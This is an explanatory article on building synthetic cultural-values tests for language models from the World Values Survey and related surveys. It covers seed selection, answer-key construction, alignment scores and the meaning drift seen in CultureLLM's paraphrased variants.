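# Using the World Values Survey and similar surveys to seed synthetic tests of cultural values in language models

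## Cultural surveys and why researchers expand them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions from people in many countries, and researchers want to know whose values the answers resemble. One common method is to give a model the questions from a survey that people around the world have already answered, then compare its answers with theirs. Because such surveys contain at most a few hundred questions, some researchers give the original questions (seed questions) to a generator, a language model that writes new versions of them (variants). They then use the variants to test other models on cultural values, or to train them.

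### The surveys

Seed questions usually come from the World Values Survey (WVS), a series of national surveys about religion, family, politics, work and trust. Ronald Inglehart of the University of Michigan started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study, and national teams have repeated it in waves about every five years. Each team conducts interviews, mostly face to face, with a sample meant to represent all adult residents of its country. According to *World Values Survey Wave 7 (2017-2022) Cross-National Data-Set WVS7v6.0.0* by Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues, the seventh wave required an effective sample of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants, and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China. Teams also had to translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. *On the Alignment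 of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports more than 50 language versions.

Wave 7 ran from 2017 to 2022, and nearly all the language-model studies that use the survey draw on it. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) reports 94,728 respondents in 64 countries or territories and 290 questions asked of everyone. Of these questions, 259 cover values and attitudes, in twelve topic groups, and 31 cover facts such as age, income and religion. Later releases are slightly larger. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German social science archive GESIS, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries or territories. Wave 8 began in January 2024, with fieldwork planned through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page. Until its data are released, tests based on the survey will compare a model released in 2026 with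 Americans interviewed in 2017.

Researchers also use three other surveys as sources of questions or as checks. One is the European Values Study, which is related to the WVS and older than it. Since 2017 the two organisations have shared a core set of questions and divided the fieldwork, with the European teams covering Europe. Their joint dataset covers 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and territories.

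Geert Hofstede's values survey comes from management research. His first study covered 116,000 people working at IBM in 40 countries. The current questionnaire has 24 questions, four for each of six dimensions, including individualism and power distance (how far the less powerful members of a society accept that power is unequal). Critics object that Hofstede equates cultures with countries and that his approach is outdated. Researchers who write variants of the questions also have a practical problem, because they can look up a country's score on each dimension but generally lack its answers to each question.

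Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, runs the Global Attitudes surveys on politics, religion, media and technology. Its *International Surveys* (2021) reports more than 800,000 interviews outside the United States, in over 110 countries. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) combined 2,203 Pew questions with 353 from wave 7 of the WVS to make GlobalOpinionQA. Each of the dataset's 2,556 multiple-choice questions comes with its answers broken down by country.

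### The Inglehart-Welzel map

Inglehart and the political scientist Christian Welzel condensed the WVS into a chart that places every country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and, as the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains, reflects how much religious doctrine matters in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values, that is, from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on well-being, individual autonomy and tolerance. Ten questions determine a country's position. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, adapted them for language models:

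| Topic | What the respondent has to judge | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Own happiness, all things together | 1 to 4 |
| Trust | Trust most people, or be very careful | Two options |
| Authority | Greater respect for authority in future | Good, bad, don't mind |
| Petitions | Signing a petition | Have done, might do, would never do |
| God | Importance of God in own life | 1 to 10 |
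| Homosexuality | How justifiable it is | 1 to 10 |
| Abortion | How justifiable it is | 1 to 10 |
| National pride | Pride in own nationality | 1 to 4 |
| Aims of the country | Order, more say for the people, stable prices, free speech | The two most important |
| Raising children | Eleven qualities, such as obedience or imagination | Up to five |

To draw the map, Tao and colleagues put all ten answers on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of the answers that account for as much of the variation between respondents as possible. The first two sums, after rotation and rescaling, are the map's axes. They explain 39% of the variation, so the map leaves out most of the differences between respondents on these ten questions. A country's position is the average over its respondents, and a model's position is calculated from its own ten answers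 with the same scaling and weights.

When GPT-4o was asked to answer as an average human being, its answers were 0.20 units from Finland's position on the map and 4.10 from Jordan's. A role-play prompt, which tells the model to answer as a person from a named country, cut the distance to Jordan to 0.36 but raised the distance to Finland to 2.43. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with the newer Gemma 4. The model's default answers fell in the Catholic European part of the map, and its role-played answers moved toward the target countries but did not reach them. The ten questions are still widely used. For example, *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them unchanged.

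### One question, two countries and a model

For example, interviewers ask whether, generally speaking, most people can be trusted or one has to be "very careful in dealing with people". King's College London's *The state of social trust* (2023) compares the answers in 24 countries. In Norway, 72% of respondents said most people can be trusted, compared with 5% in Indonesia.

Tao and colleagues began their prompt with "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." They then gave the question, with trust as option A and caution as option B, and told the model to reply with only the letter and no reasons. For the role-play version, they added that the person was born in and lives in a particular country, such as Norway or Indonesia. Durmus and colleagues instead recorded the probability their model assigned to each option, which can be compared with the full distribution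 of human answers. The two can differ greatly. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model assigned a probability of 1.35% to the economy, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it.

The human figures also depend on which survey is used. Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don't around the world* (2025) reports that 53% of Indonesians and 55% of Americans think most people can be trusted, compared with 5% and 37% in wave 7 of the World Values Survey. Pew's alternative answer was that most people can't be trusted, which is much harsher than the World Values Survey's answer about having to be careful. Wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two Indonesian surveys were seven years apart and Pew's own figure for Indonesia rose by 12 points in a single year. Still, a gap of 48 points is a reason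 to be wary of assuming that similar questions will produce the same results.

### The first rewritings

Early language models could not answer survey questions directly. *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values* (Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein, 2022) tested three multilingual models trained to fill in a missing word, so the researchers turned survey questions into sentences with a gap. A Hofstede question about the importance of free time became "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", with "important" and "unimportant" as the candidate words. The score was the log probability of "important" minus that of "unimportant". The researchers wrote such probes for Hofstede's 24 questions and 238 from the WVS, machine-translated them into 13 languages, and treated each language as standing for one country.

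The models' scores differed between languages but matched the surveys poorly. For the eleven WVS topic groups in the study, correlations between model and survey scores ranged from −0.38 to 0.50, and none was statistically significant. With only thirteen countries, the test had little statistical power, so a modest real relationship could have gone undetected. The translations seem to be a minor problem at most, since native speakers of six of the languages rated how well the translations kept the meaning at 4.73 out of 5.

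The conversion changed some questions. The survey's questions on political action, like the petition question above, let people answer that they have done something, might do it or would never do it. The probe about peaceful demonstrations allowed only "always" and "never", and hardly anybody always attends demonstrations. Arora and colleagues dropped two topic groups because they saw no straightforward way to convert the questions without losing information.

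### Why researchers write variants now

Chat models can read the original questions, so researchers no longer need to rewrite them for technical reasons. They still have other reasons to, the most obvious being that there are few questions. Zhao and colleagues built more than 20 million examples from wave 7, each combining a respondent's background, a question and an answer, but these examples cover only 239 distinct value questions. The map uses ten. A construct, meaning the attitude or value that a question should measure, may have only one or two questions, so a single odd answer from the model can decide the result.

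Models sometimes give odd answers, and their answers change with the wording. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to twelve models under 30 versions of the opening instruction, in neutral, friendly and combative tones. Tone alone moved one model, Mistral-7B, by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries. In 49 of 117 cases (42%), a model's answers varied more across wordings and repeated runs than the twelve models differed from each other. That share partly reflects the choice of models. Nine of the twelve are small, with eight billion parameters or fewer, and when all twelve agree on a question, even slight variation within a model can exceed the differences between them. Still, GPT-4o's variation exceeded those differences on six of the ten questions. The obvious remedy is to average the answers over many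 paraphrases.

Rewording a question can make it less reliable, though. In an earlier run, Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because one model kept refusing to answer the original question about the importance of God. The new wording made this question the least reliable of the ten, and restoring the original wording moved it back to the middle of the ranking.

Researchers also expand surveys because models refuse some of the questions. In the same study, Llama 3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 instructions, and AceGPT, a model built for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride, so neither could be placed on the map. Other replies count as answers but give little information. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, their model chose "Depends on the situation" and added that,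 as an AI system, it does not make moral judgments. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work for the argument that explicit value questions can trigger a model's safety training and so hide its preferences. If that is right, a concrete situation that never mentions values may get a more informative answer.

The last reason researchers expand surveys is to get more training data. Zhao and colleagues complain that computer scientists lack large-scale data on the values of different cultures, and a few hundred questions provide little data for changing how a model talks about family or religion. They mention that by 2024 Li and colleagues had already fine-tuned models (trained them further) on a subset of the WVS to improve results on other cultural datasets. A generator can turn such a subset into much more text, but it adds no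 respondents, so the only human evidence behind the variants is still the answers to the seed questions.

### Testing, training and three kinds of variant

A researcher who tests a model gives it the variants and compares its replies with an answer key of recorded human answers for a country or culture. A researcher who trains a model attaches an answer to each variant and adjusts the model until it tends to give that answer. A wrong answer in the key makes the score misleading for every model tested, while a wrong answer in training data may resurface in conversations unrelated to surveys. The same material can serve both purposes. Arora and colleagues wrote their probes to measure models, and *Self-Alignment* (2024) later used 237 of them to build worked examples that are placed in the prompt to steer a model towards a country's values. When the same survey is used both to shape a model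 and to test it, the result can be criticized as circular.

Variants also differ in how far they move from the seed question. A paraphrase of the trust question, for example, is meant to ask the same thing in other words: "Is it generally safe to trust people, or is it wiser to stay on your guard?" Norwegians were never asked this version, but a researcher may assume that 72% of them would still choose trust and carry the figure over as an inherited answer.

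A new question covers the same topic but asks something different, such as whether respondents trust people they meet for the first time. The WVS also includes this question, so a generated answer can be checked against real data. King's College London reports that 64% of Chinese respondents think most people can be trusted, while 13% trust people they meet for the first time. If a generator wrote the second question from the first and kept the first one's answer, it would be wrong by 51 percentage points.

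A scenario replaces the survey question with a situation that calls for a choice or for advice. For example, it might ask whether you would accept a stranger's offer to watch your suitcase at a railway station while you buy a ticket. Scenarios are closer to what people ask chatbots about, and they give a model less reason to reply that it has no opinions. But they also introduce details the survey didn't cover, such as what is in the suitcase and how long the queue is, so a Norwegian who trusts most people might still decline the offer.

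## Choosing seed questions and building the answer key

Before a generator writes any variants, researchers must choose the survey questions to start from and decide how to turn the answers of a thousand or more people into one answer key for a country. These decisions can change a score a lot, but papers often cover them in a sentence or two.

### How researchers pick the questions

The simplest way to choose seed questions is to use nearly the whole survey. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, used 260 questions as seeds for CultureSPA, a method that trains a model on its own role-played answers to newly generated questions. This approach avoids the charge of picking convenient questions, but the survey covers some topics with many more questions than others. *ACE-Align* (2026), which also uses almost the whole questionnaire,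 counts 44 questions on social values, norms and stereotypes and only six on economic values. If every question counts equally, the social questions carry about seven times as much weight as the economic ones.

Zhao and colleagues balanced the topics in a smaller test set by taking the first three questions from each of the survey's twelve categories. This selection is rather arbitrary. It includes the survey's first question, which asks how important family is, even though people nearly everywhere say it is very important. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reused 16 of these 36 questions with the same wording, so the order of the survey's codebook still partly determines what that benchmark covers.

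For *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) wanted questions that cover many topics and that language models can answer clearly. They consulted cultural experts and language models, kept 50 questions on which both were equally confident, and used them as seeds for reworded training data. The paper doesn't explain how they measured confidence. This rule probably favours questions that models answer readily over ones they refuse. Consistent with that, the seeds include none of the survey's questions on whether abortion, divorce or homosexuality is justifiable. The three seeds under ethics are about whether a government should have the right to film people in public, monitor their e-mails or collect information about them without their knowledge.

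Another 16 seeds ask how often events such as neighbourhood robberies or voter bribery happen. The answers describe local conditions at least as much as values. A Brazilian who reports frequent robberies may simply live where they are common, and a model that learns to give the same answer has learned about crime in Brazil.

In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) compared Egypt with the United States. They used their own judgement to choose 30 questions that had no straightforward answer and left room for cultural variation. Tao and colleagues used the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. These questions make it easy to place a model among real countries, but they can't show whether it shares, say, Nigerian views on migration or corruption.

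### Choosing questions on which countries disagree

*Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) used disagreement between countries as an explicit criterion for choosing questions. To test Claude, Anthropic's language model, Pourdavood ranked the 353 World Values Survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA by how much the country averages vary. The study used 55 of them, giving priority to the most divisive and spreading them over six areas, including religion, gender and political authority. This is sensible because where all countries agree, a model's answer can't show which of them it resembles.

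Choosing the most divisive questions makes countries look further apart than they are. Suppose two countries' averages differ by 3 points on ten questions and by 0.2 points on forty others. The average gap is 0.76 points over all fifty questions, but 3 points over the ten most divisive. Real countries do agree on a lot. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) selected questions with clear positions for and against, rather than selecting for disagreement. For most pairs of countries in their study, the shares of people in favour correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. The study covered countries where people speak Danish, Dutch, English or Portuguese, so a worldwide set would probably show lower correlations.

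Divisive questions also tend to measure the same thing. Overcoming Bias' *World Value Drift*, a blog post about a study of 40 questions from 1981 to 2022, lists the seven on which countries grew apart most. Six ask whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion are justifiable, and the seventh is about obedience in children. All seven are closely tied to a single dimension, from obedience to individual freedom, along which rich Western countries have moved away from the rest. A test made of such questions measures that dimension repeatedly. A model that gives very permissive answers will then seem far from most of humanity, even if its answers about work or corruption are ordinary. Pourdavood reports that Claude falls outside the range of all country averages on most of the test questions, but acknowledges that this and the other results apply to divisive topics.

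The ranking also depends on the answer scales. Averages on a ten-point question can vary far more than averages on a two-option question, so ranking questions by variance without first rescaling the answers will fill the top of the list with ten-point questions.

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied a similar filter to the answers. They paired each of 303 Egyptian respondents with an American of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and left out every question on which the two gave the same answer. The remaining cases test whether a model can tell the two countries apart, but not whether it knows what Egyptians and Americans have in common.

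### From respondents to a key

Suppose that in some invented country 40% of respondents agree with a statement, 35% neither agree nor disagree, and 25% disagree, and that the survey codes these answers as 1, 2 and 3. Researchers have several ways to turn this into a key, and all but one of them would give the same key to a very different country:

| Type of key | Key for the invented country | A different country with the same key |
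|---|---|---|
| Majority answer | Agree | 90% agree, 5% neither, 5% disagree |
| Mean | 1.85 | 57.5% agree, 42.5% disagree |
| Share in favour | 40% | 40% agree, 60% disagree |
| Full distribution | 40%, 35%, 25% | None |

Xu and colleagues use the majority answer, meaning the most common one. Here it is "agree", although 60% of respondents chose something else. The most common answer can also change by chance. In a simple random sample of 1,200 people, the margin of error on a five-point lead is about 4.9 points, so "agree" and "neither" could be almost level in a repeat survey. If "neither" came out slightly ahead, the key would change from "agree" to "neither" without any change in public opinion.

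A model that always gave the majority answer would get a perfect score against such a key but represent the country badly. Zhao and colleagues instead compare full distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance respondents would have to move along the answer scale to turn one distribution into the other. They first rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1. In the invented country, a model that always agrees is then 0.425 away from the human answers, one that always picks "neither" is 0.325 away, and one that picks at random among the three options is 0.075 away. In their experiment, the two smallest models, Alpaca and Vicuna, did about as well as a baseline that always gave the majority answer, and worse than one that spread its answers evenly over the options.

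The mean uses every answer, but a country of moderates and a divided country can have the same mean. It also treats the steps between answers as equal, so that moving from "agree" to "neither" counts as much as moving from "neither" to "disagree". *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) makes that assumption when it converts graded answers into country means, and it turns yes-or-no answers into percentages.

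Means are also hard to compare with a model's single answer, because a country's mean reaches the end of a scale only if every respondent chooses the last option. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, the highest country mean in Pourdavood's data is 9.02 out of 10. A model that answers 10 therefore lies beyond every country, even though many people in the most permissive countries must have given the same answer. Pourdavood mentions this ceiling effect and also compared Claude with the full distributions, and this comparison ranked the countries in nearly the same order as the means did (a rank correlation of 0.94). The choice between means and distributions may therefore matter less for finding the country a model most resembles than for judging how close the resemblance is.

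Rystrøm and colleagues calculate a value polarity score for each topic, which is the share of respondents on one side of the scale. They then check whether the topics that are popular in a country are also popular in a model's simulated survey. The score is easy to understand and suits free text, since a reader or another model can usually label a statement as for or against. But it leaves out how strongly people hold their opinions, and it changes depending on whether the undecided are counted. In the invented country, 40% of all respondents are in favour, but the figure rises to 62% if the undecided are excluded. Rystrøm and colleagues count supporters among all respondents for the survey, but compare statements in favour with statements against for the models. This difference should matter less because their measure uses only the ranking of the topics.

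The full distribution keeps the most information. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) judges models against it, but, as the title implies, even a perfect match on each question separately isn't enough. A model could get the percentages right for trust and for religion without reproducing how people's answers on the two are related. Researchers also have to choose a suitable measure of distance. Some common ones, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, ignore the order of the options. Zhao and colleagues point out that if everyone in a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale, such measures treat a model that always answers 2 as no better than one that always answers 10.

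AlKhamissi and colleagues compare the model with individual respondents instead of combining them. They describe each person to the model, ask it to answer as that person, and compare its answer with the person's own. One of their scores counts exact matches, and the other gives partial credit for near misses. GPT-3.5 matched 39% of the Americans' answers and 26% of the Egyptians'. People with the same age, sex and education often disagree, which limits how high these figures can be. If such people split 40/35/25, no model could match more than 40% of them on average, however well it represented the country. The gap between the two countries is therefore more informative than either figure, though it could partly reflect different levels of disagreement within each country.

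Studies also differ in which respondents they count and how heavily. Zhao and colleagues treat "don't know" as missing data, while AlKhamissi and colleagues keep it as an answer the model has to match. Rystrøm and colleagues weight the respondents to help the answer key resemble the population. For their small test set, Zhao and colleagues instead drew five people per question from each of 46 groups defined by continent, education and type of residence. As a result, a university graduate from a city in Oceania counts as much as one from a city in Asia.

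### Merging countries

Li and colleagues trained models for nine cultures, which they defined by language. Where several countries share a language, they picked representative ones and averaged their answers. The "Arabic" answers are averages for Jordan and Iraq, and the "Spanish" answers are averages for Mexico and Argentina. If Jordanians averaged 1 on a four-point question and Iraqis averaged 3, the Arabic answer would be 2, which is typical of neither country. Li and colleagues checked for such conflicts by hand before averaging, and suggest that countries whose answers differ strongly may need separate models in future.

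The choice of countries matters as much as the averaging. Wave 7 also covered Egypt and Morocco, but the Arabic key leaves out their answers. A simple average gives Jordan the same influence as Iraq, which has about four times as many people. Li and colleagues defend using languages rather than countries because they wanted to test their models on tasks such as detecting hate speech, and test sets exist for Arabic but not for Jordan or Morocco.

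Rystrøm and colleagues compare each model with people at three levels: single countries, all speakers of a language, and the whole world. The separate levels are useful for a language like Portuguese. Brazil and Portugal have distinct patterns of values, and a pooled key alone couldn't show whether a model writing in Portuguese resembles one, the other or neither.

### The alignment score

Xu and colleagues summarise a model's closeness to a country in one number between 0 and 100. They treat the key and the model's answers as two lists of option numbers and calculate the Euclidean distance between them, which is the square root of the summed squared differences:

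alignment score = 100 × (1 − distance ÷ maximum distance)

Suppose a test has three questions with four options each. The key for a country is (1, 4, 2) and the model answers (2, 4, 4), so its answers are off by one, zero and two points. The squared differences add up to 5, so the distance is √5, or about 2.24. If every answer could be off by three points, the maximum distance would be √27, or about 5.20. The score is 100 × (1 − 2.24 ÷ 5.20), or about 57.

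The maximum can also be calculated from the answer key. When the key is 2 on a four-point scale, no answer can miss by more than two points, so the largest distance a model can actually reach in this example is √22, or 4.69. With that maximum, the same answers score 52. Xu and colleagues describe the maximum only as the largest possible difference between the selected options, which fits either calculation. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same calculation.

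A score of 57 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a model that answered 2 to all three questions without reading them would miss by one, two and zero points and get the same score. Over a long list of four-point questions with the key spread evenly across the options, answering 2 every time would earn about 59. When Xu and colleagues told Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to role-play people from 18 countries, it scored from 60 for Kenya to 73 for Canada, averaging 66. Their actual questions have scales of various lengths, so 59 isn't an exact baseline for these results, but it suggests that the useful part of the scale starts well above zero. On four-point questions, a score of 66 would correspond to a typical miss of about one point.

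The published formula uses the raw option numbers, so questions with longer scales can affect the score more. The worst possible miss adds 81 to the sum of squares on a ten-point question, 9 on a four-point question and 1 on a question with two options. Unless researchers rescale the answers first, a few ten-point questions can dominate the score. Some questions, such as the map question on the aims of the country, have options with no order, so subtracting option numbers makes no sense. Zhao and colleagues leave such questions out, and AlKhamissi and colleagues score them as right or wrong.

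### The age of the key

Wave 7 combines national surveys from different years. King's College London's *Love thy neighbour?* (2023) dates the American interviews to 2017, the Brazilian, Chinese and Egyptian ones to 2018, and the British ones to 2022. According to European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the final update in April 2024 added Indian data from 2023. A researcher who compares a model's American and Indian scores is therefore using answer keys from six years apart, before and after the pandemic, and part of any difference may come from that gap.

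Some answers also go out of date faster than others. In the study that Overcoming Bias describes, the variation between countries on whether homosexuality is justifiable more than doubled between 1981 and 2022. So an old key may be least reliable on the questions that researchers select because countries disagree about them. Asking a language model to update the key is unlikely to solve this. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared models with survey data from about 1999 to 2023 and found them much better at telling countries apart than at tracking how a country changes.

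Researchers know the data are ageing but have little choice. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) concedes this and defends the data as among the most recent and comprehensive available. *ChronoCulture* (October 2026) and *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (November) still use wave 7 as their latest.

As of December 2026, the public data from wave 8 don't seem to be out. In April, the World Values Survey's list of downloads still ended with wave 7. Canada and Thailand were the first to begin interviews, in 2024. The World Values Survey (2025) has promised the national teams access to the new data before its public release, and some teams have already announced results. El Colombiano's *Los colombianos somos felices, pero muy desconfiados* reports that 91% of Colombians in the new survey call themselves happy, while 4% think they can trust other people.

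Europe will take longer. The European Values Study's *EVS WVS cooperation agreement* (2023) schedules the joint European fieldwork for 2026 and 2027, and the study's *Survey 2026* (2025) page, updated in October 2026, reports that fieldwork has begun in several countries but not in many others. If the first wave 8 data come out before the European surveys are finished, researchers who use each country's newest answers may end up comparing Thais interviewed in 2024 with Germans interviewed in 2017 or 2018.

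## Rewording a question while keeping its recorded answer

An answer key records how people responded to one wording of each question. The easiest way to expand it is to have a generator reword the questions and keep the recorded answers. This assumes that people would respond in the same way to any question with the same meaning. CultureLLM, the 2024 training method, relies on this assumption for 500 reworded questions.

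Li and colleagues write each seed as a pair (x, y), where x is the question and y is a culture's recorded answer. The question is the same for every culture and only the answer differs. On whether men make better political leaders than women, for example, y is "disagree" for the English-speaking culture and "strongly agree" for the Arabic one. The generator rewrites the question as x′ and leaves the answer alone:

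(x, y) → (x′, y)

The y on the right is inherited from the original question, since no respondent ever answered x′. Li and colleagues sensibly let the model write only the questions, because a model that also wrote the answers might put its own cultural bias into them.

### From 50 seeds to 500 variants

The procedure has five steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the seed. The prompt requests sentences that differ in structure but have the same meaning.
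2. A filter discards rewrites that seem to have changed the meaning. BERT, an older language model, converts the seed and the rewrite into vectors (lists of numbers), and the filter keeps the rewrite if their cosine similarity is above 0.8. This measure is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.
3. NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit, marks nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that could be replaced. The sentence becomes a template with gaps.
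4. GPT-4 suggests synonyms that suit the context, and the program puts some of them into the gaps at random.
5. The filter runs again, and every sentence that passes inherits the seed's answer.

Each of the 50 seeds has five templates, and each template produces two finished sentences, for a total of 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 variants. All nine cultures share the same English sentences, so the 500 variants become 4,500 training pairs. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the seeds and variants together for about $6 per model.

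The wording had already changed once before it reached GPT-4. Jordanians answered in Arabic, but the training data pair their answers with the English questionnaire. A similarity threshold can't ensure that answers stay comparable, but the survey's national teams at least translate with that aim.

### How "proud" became "vanity"

One seed is the statement "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents proud", with four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Among the rewrites that passed the filter, Li and colleagues list one about the goal "to bring vanity to my parents", which means making them conceited. A person who strongly agrees with the seed has no reason to agree with this variant, but the variant inherits the seed's answer. Another rewrite on the list mentions "making my parents dignified", which suggests that they aren't dignified yet.

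The program next treated "vanity" as a replaceable word. One finished sentence replaces it with "pride", which happens to correct the mistake. Another keeps "vanity" and changes "goal" to "hope". The paper gives both as examples of the program's output, without comment.

The filter could miss this for two reasons. BERT learned its vectors by predicting missing words, so words that fit the same gaps tend to get similar vectors. "Pride" and "vanity" fit many of the same gaps, and so do opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". A single word also has little weight in a long sentence. The "pride" and "vanity" versions have 16 words each and differ in one. If every word had its own unrelated vector, and a sentence's vector were the sum of them, the cosine similarity between the versions would still be 0.95. BERT is more complicated than that, but a threshold that accepts one sentence will usually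 accept another with nearly the same vector.

A stricter threshold might make things worse. It would favour sentences that share most of their words with the seed, so it would discard a good paraphrase with a new structure before a near-copy with one wrong word. Running the filter again doesn't help much either, because it will tend to repeat its mistakes.

One such variant probably does little harm in training, because the seed's other nine variants may still pair the right idea with the right answer. It would matter more in a test, where a model that sensibly rejected the statement about vanity would lose marks.

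### Checking that the meaning survived

Li and colleagues checked their variants using a sample of 100 pairs, each made up of a seed and one of its variants. They hired 50 people aged 22 to 26, who were studying English or had a degree in it, to score the similarity of the pairs from 1 (distinctly different ideas) to 5 (the same information in different words). GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro also rated the pairs.

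| Rater | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 50 people | 4.60 |
| GPT-4 | 4.99 |
| Gemini Pro | 4.93 |

From these ratings they conclude that the similarity exceeds 96.5%. The average of all three rows, 4.84 out of 5, is above that figure, but only because the two models' scores raise it. The human score alone is 92% of the maximum, and GPT-4, which gave the highest score, was rating sentences it had written.

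An average can also hide a few bad variants. If 90 pairs scored 5 and ten scored 1, the mean would be 4.60. The paper reports a spread of 0.28 around the human average without explaining whether it is between raters or between pairs. If it is between pairs, badly drifted variants must have been very rare in the sample, but if it is between raters, there could have been ten of them.

The larger problem is that the raters compared only the sentences' meanings. They were not asked whether a Turk or a Korean would give the same answer to both, and as English graduates in their twenties, they would have had little basis for judging that.

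### How many variants help

To test whether the variants helped, Li and colleagues compared how models trained with and without them performed on tasks such as detecting hate speech and spam. Training on the 50 seeds alone had mixed results, and it made the model worse on the Korean tasks. Adding the GPT-4 rewrites from the first stage improved the average score, and adding the synonym stage improved it further. The comparison didn't include a model trained on the 50 seeds repeated eleven times, so it's hard to tell how much of the gain came from new wordings and how much from additional training on the same answers.

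They also varied the number of variants, adding 0, 100, 500 or 1,000 to the seeds. Performance on most tasks rose up to 500, and at 1,000 it fell on all of them. With only four settings, the best number could be anywhere between 100 and 1,000. They attribute the fall to overfitting, meaning that GPT-3.5 had learned what it could from the seeds with 500 variants and then began to learn the training sentences too closely. This is plausible, since at 1,000 variants the model sees each recorded answer about 20 times. But the quality of the variants may also have fallen, because a generator that needs more and more synonyms for the same 50 questions will probably use stranger ones. The paper has no separate equivalence ratings for the larger set.

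A second measurement also favoured 500. For each variant, Li and colleagues calculated the distance between its vector and that of the nearest seed, using a different embedding model from OpenAI, and averaged these distances over all M variants:

diversity gain = (1/M) × Σ (distance from each variant to its nearest seed)

The set of 500 had the highest diversity gain, but this measure can't distinguish a new wording of the same question from a different question. If the seed question is about pride, a variant about vanity is further from it than another variant about pride, so the vanity variant would probably raise the diversity gain.

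Li and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their variants are diverse only in their sentences and words. The 500 variants cover the same 50 opinions as the seeds.

### Same meaning, different answer

GPT-4 wrote these sentences in 2023 or 2024, and a current generator would be much less likely to offer parents vanity. But even a generator that keeps a question's meaning can't ensure that people would answer both wordings the same way. Survey researchers have tested this since the 1940s with split-ballot experiments, in which they divide a sample at random, give each half a different wording and compare the answers.

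The classic case is an experiment Donald Rugg reported in 1941. Half the respondents said whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half said whether it should forbid them. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, report that 62% would not allow the speeches and 46% would forbid them. Frankovic, director of surveys at CBS News, gives the figures as 75% and 54% in *Forbid Or Allow?*. The two sets of figures are consistent if about one respondent in six had no opinion and Frankovic left those people out.

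Later experiments had varied results. The 1970s row comes from Brookings' *Is popular rule possible*, which describes three experiments by the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser. The two 1989 rows come from Frankovic.

| Question put to Americans | Would not allow | Would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, 1941 | 62% | 46% |
| A speech by a communist, mid-1970s | 44 to 48% | About half as many |
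| Marriages between blacks and whites, 1989 | 32% | 19% |
| A speech by an admitted communist, 1989 | 35% | 34% |

The gap between wordings of the question about communist speakers was more than 20 points in the 1970s but had nearly disappeared by 1989, so researchers who measure a wording effect once can't assume it will last. Frankovic adds that double-digit differences are uncommon.

Researchers disagree about why asking whether to "forbid" something gives different results from asking whether to "allow" it. *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, a study of four experiments with 1,008 German adults, attributes the difference to indifferent people, who answer "no" to both questions because they want neither to forbid something nor to endorse it. Holleman (1999) asked whether the two verbs bring different attitudes to mind, or whether people have the same attitude but translate it into the answer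 options differently. A later article, *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, supports the second explanation and concludes that both questions measure the attitude equally well.

If this conclusion is right, inherited answers may be inaccurate even when a paraphrase measures the same construct as its seed and every rater gives it a 5, because a different percentage of people may agree with the new wording. For example, a generator could easily turn CultureLLM's seed about the government's right to film people in public into a question about whether the law should forbid such filming. Reversing the answers would preserve the meaning, but the recorded percentages might not apply to the new question.

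### A replication that needs care

The best-known modern repetition of Rugg's experiment seems to show a much larger effect than the original. Klein and colleagues ran it in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants, mostly students and online volunteers, and replaced "the United States" with the name of the country where each sample took part. The difference was statistically significant in 97% of the samples. Cohen's d, which expresses differences in standard deviations, was 1.96 overall, compared with 0.65 for the original.

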